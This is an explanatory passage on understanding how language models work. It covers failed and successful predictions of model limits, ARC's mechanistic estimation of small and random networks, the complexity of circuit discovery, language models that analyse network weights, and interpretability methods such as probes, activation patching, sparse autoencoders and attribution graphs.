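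Tools also weaken the claim about checking. Sikka and Sikka calculate that confirming the shortest route through 20 cities means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes, but they get this number by ruling out every shortcut. A method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 needs about $20^2 \times 2^{20}$ steps, or 420 million, which a laptop can do in seconds. Many answers, such as the factors of a large number, are also much easier to check than to find.

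The paper concedes that composite systems and several language models working together can do more than one model alone. An agent is usually a composite system made up of a model that runs many times and software that executes its code. The conclusion about agents therefore doesn't follow, and the long tasks in METR's tests show that it was also wrong as a forecast.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, that models do worse when they can't write out intermediate steps. In an early experiment that Kurtulush cites, training a model with 6 billion parameters to give only the final answer cut its score on school maths problems from 20.6 to 5.2 per cent.

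### Rare answers and hidden letters

Some predictions based on how language models work have done much better. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked what errors to expect from a system trained to predict the next token of internet text. They predicted that its accuracy would depend on how common the right answer is, even in tasks where this should make no difference.

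One test in "Embers of Autoregression" used a simple cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The rule makes an unusual sentence no harder to decode than an ordinary one. But GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. It also did better on common tasks, such as multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than on rarer ones, such as multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

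The reasoning behind the prediction resembles Bayes' rule. For a given coded message,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{message}) \propto P(\text{message} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer}).$$

Suppose the model's imperfect reading of the code favours the right sentence over a similar wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common in ordinary text. The model will then favour the wrong sentence by 10 to 1. If a better model's reading favours the right sentence by 10,000 to 1, that model will favour the right sentence by 100 to 1 overall. The argument therefore predicts that errors will tend towards common sentences and will become rarer as models get better at the task.

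In 2024 McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason in writing. It was much more accurate than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer or the task was common. Several generations of models have followed, so the test doesn't settle how much of the gap remains in 2026. A current model is unlikely to score as low as 13 per cent on the cipher, since it can work through the message letter by letter or run a program that decodes it.

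The other success concerns spelling. In 2024 several chatbots became notorious for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. Such a simple question can be difficult because the tokenizer converts text into numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. When a user asks how many times "p" occurs in "unhappiness", the model may receive the word as 359, 71 and 66291. The last fragment contains two p's, but this cannot be worked out from the number 66291. The model can learn it only from training text that reveals how the fragment is spelled.

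This explanation also predicts that the errors should go away when each letter has its own token. Putting spaces between the letters usually does this, and so gives the model the information it was missing. A model that reasons in writing can do the same by spelling out the word before it counts. Such mistakes have therefore become a poor guide to what current models can do. The explanation still applies to a model that uses multi-letter tokens and has to answer at once, although a larger model may have learned more spellings.

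### What the successful predictions had in common

The arguments that failed all treated a limit on one pass as a limit on the whole process. Each pass outputs one token and does a fixed amount of work, but later passes can use what earlier ones wrote and computed, so a limit on one pass need not limit the whole answer. LeCun's argument and Sikka and Sikka's each depended on a further premise about how the passes combine, and in each case that premise was false or untested.

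They also claimed that there were things no model of this kind could do. A claim like that has to hold for every possible set of weights, so one trained model that plans a rhyme is enough to refute it. McCoy and colleagues made a more modest claim about what training would tend to produce, and compared two versions of the same task. The explanation of spelling errors is similarly modest, since it concerns what a model receives as input and allows that the model may get the missing information in some other way.

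The successful arguments were also easier to test. They predicted which of two questions would be harder for a model, and anyone could check by asking both. LeCun never measured $e$, so a supporter of his argument could account for any long correct answer by assuming a smaller value. Only the additional claim that the problem couldn't be fixed could be clearly tested.

Even the accurate predictions hold only under particular conditions. McCoy and colleagues based theirs on training to predict internet text, and developers have since added a great deal of training that rewards correct answers. Models can also use better tools and longer reasoning to get around weaknesses that remain in a single forward pass. Anyone using such a prediction in 2026 has to check whether the original conditions still hold for the model in question.

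## Is the number of parameters the real obstacle?

Size isn't the only obstacle to understanding language models, since even a model with a few hundred parameters can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tries to deduce how models behave from their weights, released *AlgZoo*, a set of transformers and recurrent networks (which take in a sequence one item at a time) with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Each model performs a simple task, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest model that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432, few enough to read in about seven minutes, but failed to understand it to the same degree.

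### What ARC counts as an explanation

Most interpretability researchers want an explanation that a person can follow, whereas ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of how well a model performs, which is a number deduced from the model's weights. Running the model on random inputs and counting the correct answers also gives an estimate, but requires assuming that those inputs are typical of the rest.

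Eric Neyman's *ARC progress update* (2025) explains the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a case like this. A crude analysis suggests that a model outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The model has 1,000 possible inputs, and it outputs 1 on all 100 that are tested. Sampling gives an estimated average output of 1. In a mechanistic estimate, the 100 known results count as 1 and the other 900 inputs keep the original guess of 0.5, which gives an average of 0.55. This estimate can rise only if someone finds a reason in the weights for the output to be 1.

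A mechanistic estimate can also be poor. If a model has to choose one of ten positions, 10 per cent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that takes no analysis at all. ARC therefore compares its estimates with sampling. If the true accuracy is $p$ and someone tests the model on $N$ random inputs, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}.$$

If a model is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 tests typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method matches sampling if its estimate is at least as close with the same amount of computation.

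ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such a method always exists, as long as it receives suitable advice about the model's structure. Neyman allows this advice to be as long as the network and as hard for a person to read. The advice could then contain the answer, so the full version of the principle requires the method to do well on randomly chosen questions.

ARC also considered a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic method can always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that do this for several kinds of problem, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic method match sampling.

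To judge whether it fully understands a model, ARC uses a second measure, surprise accounting. A yes-or-no check that was equally likely to go either way adds one bit of surprise, and a result that had one chance in 1,024 adds ten. The total includes every check in the explanation, plus whatever is still surprising about the model's accuracy afterwards. ARC considers the model fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. If training had amounted to picking the best of 1,024 random settings, for example, the limit would be ten bits. An explanation with a higher total relies on coincidences that training can't account for, so it probably leaves out the reason for some of them.

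### A model with ten parameters

The simplest model that ARC works through receives two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and has to point to the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two neurons, whose values make up the vector $h$:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x_0), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{rec}}\,h_1 + W_{\text{in}}\,x_1), \qquad \text{scores} = W_{\text{out}}\,h_2.$$

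The three matrices have 2, 4 and 4 entries. It is possible to rescale the neurons without changing the output, so the researchers did this until the entries of $W_{\text{in}}$ were 1 and −1. The recurrent matrix then has the form

$$W_{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} -a & b \\ c & -d \end{pmatrix},$$

where $a$ and $d$ lie between 0 and 1, and $b$ and $c$ are at least 1. Let $\Delta$ be the score for $x_1$ minus the score for $x_0$. The model picks $x_1$ if $\Delta$ is positive and $x_0$ if it is negative. The signs in $W_{\text{out}}$ imply that $\Delta$ equals a positive number $\beta$ times the second neuron's final value, minus a positive number $\alpha$ times the first neuron's. Working through the ReLUs gives six regions, and $\Delta$ is a different linear formula in each:

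| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above $c\,x_0$ | $-\alpha(x_1 - a x_0)$ |
| Positive | Between $a\,x_0$ and $c\,x_0$ | $(\alpha a + \beta c)\,x_0 - (\alpha+\beta)\,x_1$ |
| Positive | Below $a\,x_0$ | $\beta(c x_0 - x_1)$ |
| Negative | Above $d\,x_0$ | $-\alpha(x_1 - b x_0)$ |
| Negative | Between $b\,x_0$ and $d\,x_0$ | $(\alpha b + \beta d)\,x_0 - (\alpha+\beta)\,x_1$ |
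| Negative | Below $b\,x_0$ | $\beta(d x_0 - x_1)$ |

The model is always right in four of these regions. For instance, if $x_0$ is positive and $x_1$ is above $c\,x_0$, then $x_0$ is the smaller number and $\Delta$ is negative, as it should be. Mistakes are possible only in the two middle regions, which contain the line where $x_0$ equals $x_1$. There the model is always right only if the numbers that multiply $x_0$ and $x_1$ are exactly equal. In the trained model they agree to within about one part in $2^{11}$, or 2,048.

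This is enough to calculate the error rate. The model switches its answer along a line slightly tilted from the correct one. A difference of one part in 2,048 tilts a diagonal line by $1/4{,}096$ of a radian, so the two wedges between the lines, where the model answers wrongly, together span $1/2{,}048$ of a radian. The inputs follow a bell curve and are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the predicted error rate is this angle divided by the $2\pi$ radians in a full circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate the researchers measured. Estimating the rate as closely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

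The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- The researchers checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether each entry of the recurrent matrix was larger or smaller than 1 in size, which adds 14 bits.
- In each of the four outer regions, they checked which of the two multipliers was larger, which adds 4 bits.
- In the two middle regions, they found that the multipliers agreed to one part in $2^{11}$. This adds 11 bits for each region, or 22 in total.

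The researchers consider it plausible that training did about 40 bits of optimisation, so they are fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. They also used it to improve the model. The multipliers match exactly when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ all equal 1, so they wrote a set of weights by hand that never gives a wrong answer.

Checking every region works only for very small models, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of successive steps. One model with 32 parameters finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. Even for this model, the researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Their estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. They again wrote a better model by hand, with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

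### A model with 432 parameters

The model they could not fully explain has 16 neurons and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. It applies a ReLU 160 times per list. Each ReLU either passes a number on or outputs zero, so there are up to $2^{160}$ patterns, or about $10^{48}$. Many of these can't occur, but there are still too many regions to check one by one, so the researchers looked for recognisable parts of the model instead.

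They found that neurons 2 and 4 are nearly independent of the others. If $u$ and $v$ are their values and $x$ is the next number in the list, the new values are approximately

$$u' = \mathrm{ReLU}(u+v), \qquad v' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - u - v).$$

Together they keep track of the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Both start at zero:

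| Next number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, so these values help to locate the largest number. The researchers extended the idea by hand-writing the weights of a 22-neuron model that computes the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. The model is right 99 per cent of the time.

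The researchers didn't get much further with the trained model. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and they couldn't match most of the trained neurons with those in the handwritten version. They also ignored the small errors in formulas like the two above, and these errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. Most importantly, they couldn't use what they knew to produce a good estimate of the 95.3 per cent. They have challenged others to match sampling on this model, and say that success would be "a major research breakthrough".

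Readers of the post have since made some progress. One found a way to predict the values of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 quite well from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, and the model then got every answer right. This reader also worked out which ReLUs are on for each arrangement of those two numbers, so the rest of the calculation is linear in each case. But both readers discovered many of these patterns by running the model, and ARC's standard requires deducing them from the weights.

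### Is this a reasonable standard?

A critic could say that ARC understands the 432-parameter model better than it admits. People can know how a clock works without being able to calculate how many seconds it will lose in a year. The formulas for neurons 2 and 4 are a discovery about the model, even though they don't give its accuracy. The accuracy depends on every small imperfection in the weights, and many of these may have no interesting explanation.

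ARC could reply that people often need to know about the imperfections. For example, Gao and colleagues' account of how a model counts brackets predicted when the model would make mistakes, which an account of only its correct behaviour couldn't do.

The standard is also too lenient in one way, because a computer could produce an excellent estimate from advice that no person can read, and nobody would then understand the model in the ordinary sense. ARC accepts this and calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". Neyman also concedes that "mechanistic" has no formal definition, so whether a method qualifies is partly a matter of judgement.

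Very small models might also be unusually hard to read. A model with only 16 neurons may have to use each of them for several purposes, and one of the readers found that disabling almost any neuron did serious damage. A larger network has room to use different neurons for different functions. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are far larger, yet they have a short description. That description doesn't meet ARC's standard, but nobody has described the 432-parameter model as completely. If small models are harder for this reason, the number of parameters is an even worse guide to difficulty.

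### Networks that get easier as they get wider

ARC's later work includes a case in which larger networks are easier to analyse. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies feed-forward networks with random weights, like those a network has before training. It estimates a particular network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them.

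Their method follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network. It starts with each neuron's average, then adds how neurons vary together in pairs and in larger groups. (Statisticians call these quantities cumulants.) We can calculate how each layer changes them. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can calculate without sampling that the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40.

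Width helps because each neuron adds up many small, nearly unrelated contributions, and such sums come close to a bell curve. The wider the layer, the smaller the deviations. If the method keeps track of groups of up to $K$ neurons, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$, where $n$ is the width. With $K = 2$, doubling the width makes the squared error four times smaller. Wu and colleagues proved that for a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error $\varepsilon$, the computation grows as follows:

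$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{their best method: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof assumes polynomials in place of ReLUs, but the experiments used networks with ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. The four-layer network has 327,680 weights, over 750 times as many as the trained model that ARC could not fully explain.

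Lillicrap and Kording object to the comparison with a gas because training adjusts every weight separately. Their objection doesn't apply to networks with random weights, which are more like molecules. Each random weight is chosen without regard to the others, so the weights' effects mostly average out, and the average becomes more predictable as the number of weights grows.

Training removes this advantage. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that in a trained network, some relations among groups of neurons can become much more important than they would be by chance. With 256 neurons in a layer, a table of all relations among groups of three has 16.8 million entries, and a table for groups of four has 4.3 billion. A method can't store all of these relations for a large network, so it needs information about which ones training has made important.

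Wu and colleagues saw a sign of this problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because their method has good guarantees only for random networks. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random remainder. Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes a plan to monitor training, detect structure as it enters the model and turn it into advice for the estimator. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center concedes that designing good methods for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models".

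Depth is a problem even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues' method began to do worse than sampling at eight hidden layers when it tracked groups of four neurons. ARC then held a public contest to improve on the method. The first phase used networks with 32 layers and a width of 256. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), reports that the gain from ARC's own method, when it tracked groups of up to three neurons, fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations on sampling. To make methods like ARC's more competitive, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, which raised the number of parameters from 2.1 million to 16.8 million.

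### Searching for a circuit

Size could still matter if finding an explanation means searching through too many possibilities. Suppose someone wants the smallest group of neurons that can perform a task without the others. There are 65,536 groups to try with 16 neurons, and about $10^{30}$ with 100. Each additional neuron doubles the number of groups, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more neurons in the same time.

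A better method than trying every group may exist, but probably not one that is fast for every network. If inputs are 0 or 1, a ReLU can compute AND as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ and NOT as $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. These two are enough to build any logical formula, so for any formula there is a network whose last neuron is active exactly when the formula is true. Even deciding whether this one neuron is ever active requires deciding whether any combination of inputs makes the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem. A fast method for all cases would prove that P equals NP, which most theorists don't believe.

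Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the worst case, even for plain feed-forward networks. Some remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough. They also identified more modest questions that a computer can answer efficiently.

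These results concern the hardest possible networks, which training may not produce. Gao and colleagues found small circuits in their sparse models without trying every combination. But the results do limit how much faster computers can help. If a trained network resembles the hard cases, exhaustive search becomes hopeless at around a hundred neurons, well before the network reaches a trillion parameters. Researchers then have to rely on some regularity in the network that narrows the search.

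### Language models as readers

People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so their memory might be the real limit. Language models have recently made it possible to test this. On 2 November 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could work directly with the weights of other networks, a practice they called weight-space programming. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), GPT-6 Astra identified the game a small network was trained to play, and repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5 per cent of its weights. *WeightBench* (2026) notes that some of the experiments gave the model only the raw weights, while others let it analyse them with code or see some of the network's behaviour.

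The most extensive follow-up is *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,461 problems about small networks, such as repairing one, merging two or determining the largest output one can produce. The model could write programs to analyse the weights, but it couldn't train anything or run a network more than 50 times. It solved 83 per cent of the problems, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer. In almost half of its successes, it never ran the network.

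One of these problems involved a recurrent network of about 20 units that contained six counters. GPT-6 Astra had to work out how many steps the network would take before its outputs repeated, a number that could exceed $10^{13}$. It identified the counters in the weights and combined their periods, much as someone can work out that two lights flashing every 4 and every 6 seconds will flash together every 12. It solved all 20 versions without running the network. A person could have followed each step of this reasoning, but would have found it tedious to recover the counters from a list of numbers that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had shuffled and rescaled.

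GPT-6 Astra solved every problem in which a program had written the weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. Most of those problems also depended on how the network would respond to photographs that GPT-6 Astra hadn't seen, so the weights didn't fully determine the answer. On problems with trained weights, it failed 31 per cent of the time when the answer depended on unseen data and 6 per cent of the time when it didn't.

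A network that someone wrote with a program has a short description by design, which is the program itself. The results therefore suggest that an AI can find such a description when there is one, at least in a small network. They are weaker evidence about trained networks, which may not have one. The failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined closely usually came from a false assumption that GPT-6 Astra hadn't checked, and short programs could solve many of the problems, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to be the cause. The limit also isn't fixed, since the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29 of 30 especially hard problems, compared with 13 for GPT-6 Astra.

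The number of weights does matter when a model or person reads them without tools. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (Oksanen, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and one of Anthropic's models could correctly explain a tractor-steering controller with 253 parameters. It also cites a study in which GPT-6 Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably but did worse with 3,457. A person with pen and paper would probably struggle with fewer weights than that. Code removes much of this difficulty, because a program can do arithmetic on any number of weights once a person or model has decided what to calculate.

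Knowing what the numbers refer to is a separate problem. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 was given only the weights of small image-recognition networks and had to say what they were trained on. It found real structure but often misinterpreted it. It answered CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small pictures, both for networks trained on that collection and for networks trained on pictures of fast food. In one case it gave the label "frog" to an output that depended on a feature that responded most strongly to trees. The weights show how a network combines pixels, but they don't name what is in the pictures.

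A system can simulate a network without being able to explain it. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model with 3 billion parameters that was trained to predict the output of tiny transformers from their weights. The model was right 99 per cent of the time on transformers it hadn't seen in training, but it did this by learning to carry out the forward pass in steps, which ordinary software can already do.

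### Which argument from size survives

The argument that there are too many numbers for a person to read is the weakest. ARC's researchers could read all 432 parameters of their model and still couldn't account for its accuracy, and computers can go through far larger lists. Size does multiply the work once a method exists, since a large model could contain millions of circuits. That is a reason to automate a working method, but no method yet meets ARC's standard for the 432-parameter model.

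A single weight often means nothing by itself, but this has little to do with the network's size. It already happens in a network with 16 neurons, where the running maximum is the sum of two neurons' values and neither neuron holds it alone. It is unknown whether 11 of the other neurons also form meaningful combinations.

The argument that a model may have no short description is the strongest, though it needs some revision. A network with random weights has no short description, since the only way to specify it is to list every weight. Yet Wu and colleagues can estimate its average output with less computation than sampling requires. People can therefore learn something useful about a network as a whole without a short description of its weights. Explanation becomes difficult when training makes the output depend on a great many particular relations among neurons, because the explanation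 has to include each of them. Nobody knows how many such relations a large language model has, and its number of parameters gives only an upper limit.

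## How far current methods explain large models

Most research on the inner workings of large language models starts from a model's activations rather than its weights. Researchers run the model on a text, look for features in the activations, trace how one feature influences another, and then change something inside the model to test their account. Since 2025 they have done this with commercial models as well as small ones.

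### Three features in two dimensions

A single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. Elhage and colleagues developed this explanation using small networks in 2022.

Two neurons can hold two features without loss, as in the earlier example with sport and animals. With three features, this no longer works in every case. Suppose a model has to record how much a text is about sport ($a_1$), animals ($a_2$) and music ($a_3$), and gives each topic a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

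$$f_1=(1,\,0),\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The activation is $x = a_1f_1 + a_2f_2 + a_3f_3$, so the two neurons have the values

$$x_1 = a_1 - \tfrac12 a_2 - \tfrac12 a_3, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\,(a_2 - a_3).$$

Neither neuron stands for a topic. The value of $x_1$, for example, rises with sport and falls with either animals or music. A later layer can still read off each topic by multiplying $x$ by that topic's direction and replacing negative results with zero:

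| Topics in the text | Reading for sport | Reading for animals | Reading for music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport and animals | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are right for a text with one topic, too low for a text with two, and useless for a text with all three. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each topic appears in 5 per cent of texts, independently of the others, about 0.7 per cent of texts contain two or more.

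Real models have many more dimensions. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, and two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by about 0.009, where 1 means identical. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, with little interference between them. Researchers don't know the features' directions in advance, so they have to find them.

### Probes, the logit lens and patching

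The simplest way to look for a feature is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, such as polite and rude messages, and record the activation $x$ that each produces at one layer. They then fit a logistic regression that predicts from $x$ whether a text is polite. If the probe classifies new texts correctly, the activation contains information about politeness, though the model may not use it.

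A good score can also come partly from the dataset. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) used a related method to predict, from a word's embedding, the properties people had listed for it. The method scored 0.25 on one dataset, where the highest possible score was 0.27. They write that it did nearly as well with shuffled properties, but their own results show a drop to 0.10. With completely random values, it scored 0.01. The embeddings therefore contain information about the properties, but the method could get a fair part of the score without it.

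They also warn against treating attention patterns as explanations. Even after they shuffled the token embeddings, the patterns still looked linguistically sensible, so a head that attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog" may not have picked out a kind of animal. By the middle layers, each position's vector mixed information from many positions, so it no longer stood for a single word.

The logit lens, one of the methods that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) cover in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, requires no training. It relies on the fact that each layer only adds to the residual stream. If we ignore the final normalisation, the scores for the next token are

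$$W_U h_L = W_U h_\ell + W_U\,(\text{everything added after layer } \ell).$$

The term $W_U h_\ell$ gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped at layer $\ell$. Researchers can compute it for each layer to track how the model's best guess changes. In early layers the guesses are often nonsense, possibly because the model stores information there in a form that the final matrix can't decode properly. A variant called the tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer. Both versions can represent a layer's information only as tokens from the vocabulary.

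Activation patching tests whether information affects the output. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the same sentence about Oakland with "Sacramento". Researchers then do the following:

1. They run the model on the Oakland sentence and store its activations.
2. They run it on the Dallas sentence, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the stored one.
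3. They check how far the answer has moved towards "Sacramento".

If $D$ is the score for "Sacramento" minus the score for "Austin", the size of the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Dallas}}}{D_{\text{Oakland}} - D_{\text{Dallas}}}.$$

If $D$ is −4 for Dallas, 4 for Oakland and 2 after the patch, the patch has produced 75 per cent of the full change. Repeating this at every layer and position maps where the model holds the information that decides the answer. Unlike a probe, the experiment establishes cause and effect. It can still mislead, because other parts of the model sometimes compensate for the change, and because mixing two runs may produce a state the model never reaches on its own.

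### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that someone has thought of. Sparse autoencoders search for features that nobody has specified in advance. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, in this case the activation $x$. In the version that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe, it computes

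$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. The columns together make up a dictionary. There are often 16 to 64 times as many features as dimensions, so for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with a width of 2,304, a typical dictionary has 73,728 features. Training minimises

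$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert_1\right],$$

where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the strengths and $\lambda$ determines how much they count.

The example with three topics shows why the second term is necessary. The activation $(1, 0)$ equals $f_1$, which represents a text about sport. It also equals $2f_1 + f_2 + f_3$, because the three directions add up to zero. Both descriptions reproduce the activation exactly, but the penalty is $\lambda$ for the first and $4\lambda$ for the second, so training favours the single-topic description. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the few strongest features.

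A person or a language model has to name each of the autoencoder's features by reading the passages in which the feature is strongest and writing a label, such as "legal terminology".

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder can show that a model represents Texas, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. A transcoder learns to imitate a computation rather than reproduce an activation. It is trained to predict a feed-forward network's output from the network's input, again using only a few features at a time.

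Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ the output of the feed-forward network there, then

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

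JumpReLU outputs its input unchanged if the input exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and $y^\ell$, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features.

Replacing every feed-forward network with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model that roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of prompts, in a sample that left out the easiest cases. Small errors in early layers grow in later ones.

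To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy. They record the error $e^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ at each layer and position and add it back. They also keep the attention weights and normalisation constants at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make the outputs match with any transcoder, however bad.

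The corrections do make the analysis simple. With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum,

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ its connection to feature $t$. An attribution graph draws each feature as a point and each term $a_s w_{s\to t}$ as an arrow. Tokens and error terms are points too, but no arrows lead to an error term, because nobody knows what produced it.

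Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers remove those that matter least. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important points comes from known sources. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 for a graph with 236 points, 0.70 for one with 55, and 0.58 for one with 27. After removing arrows, the researchers group similar features by hand and label the groups.

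### Arithmetic and geography in a commercial model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. This is the study that found the planned rhymes.

For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to lead to "Austin". It also had a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin". The researchers tested this account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento", which memorising the sentence about Dallas would not explain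 on its own.

The researchers found that the model adds numbers using parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path produces an estimate near 92, while another computes that the answer ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. The second path uses what the researchers call lookup table features, which respond to a particular pair of final digits.

The arithmetic of a single unit explains why the model needs such a step. Suppose a unit's input is $u(m) + v(n)$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers to add, and we want it to respond whenever they sum to 5. Then

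$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)].$$

If both brackets on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too, so the unit also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single unit therefore can't detect a sum of 5 directly, so the model has to detect particular pairs first.

The same features also activate on text that contains no visible sum. In a list of references, an article from volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* activated the feature for 6 plus 9. The journal's founding date puts volume 36 in 1995, and the model correctly predicted that year. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This is stronger evidence than the original sum because the model used the features in text that nobody had chosen for studying arithmetic.

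Other tests gave less consistent results. Suppressing the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59 changed the answer to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. Many interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of the opposite, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual level. This worked in English, French and Chinese, although the features came from an English prompt.

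### What the graphs leave out

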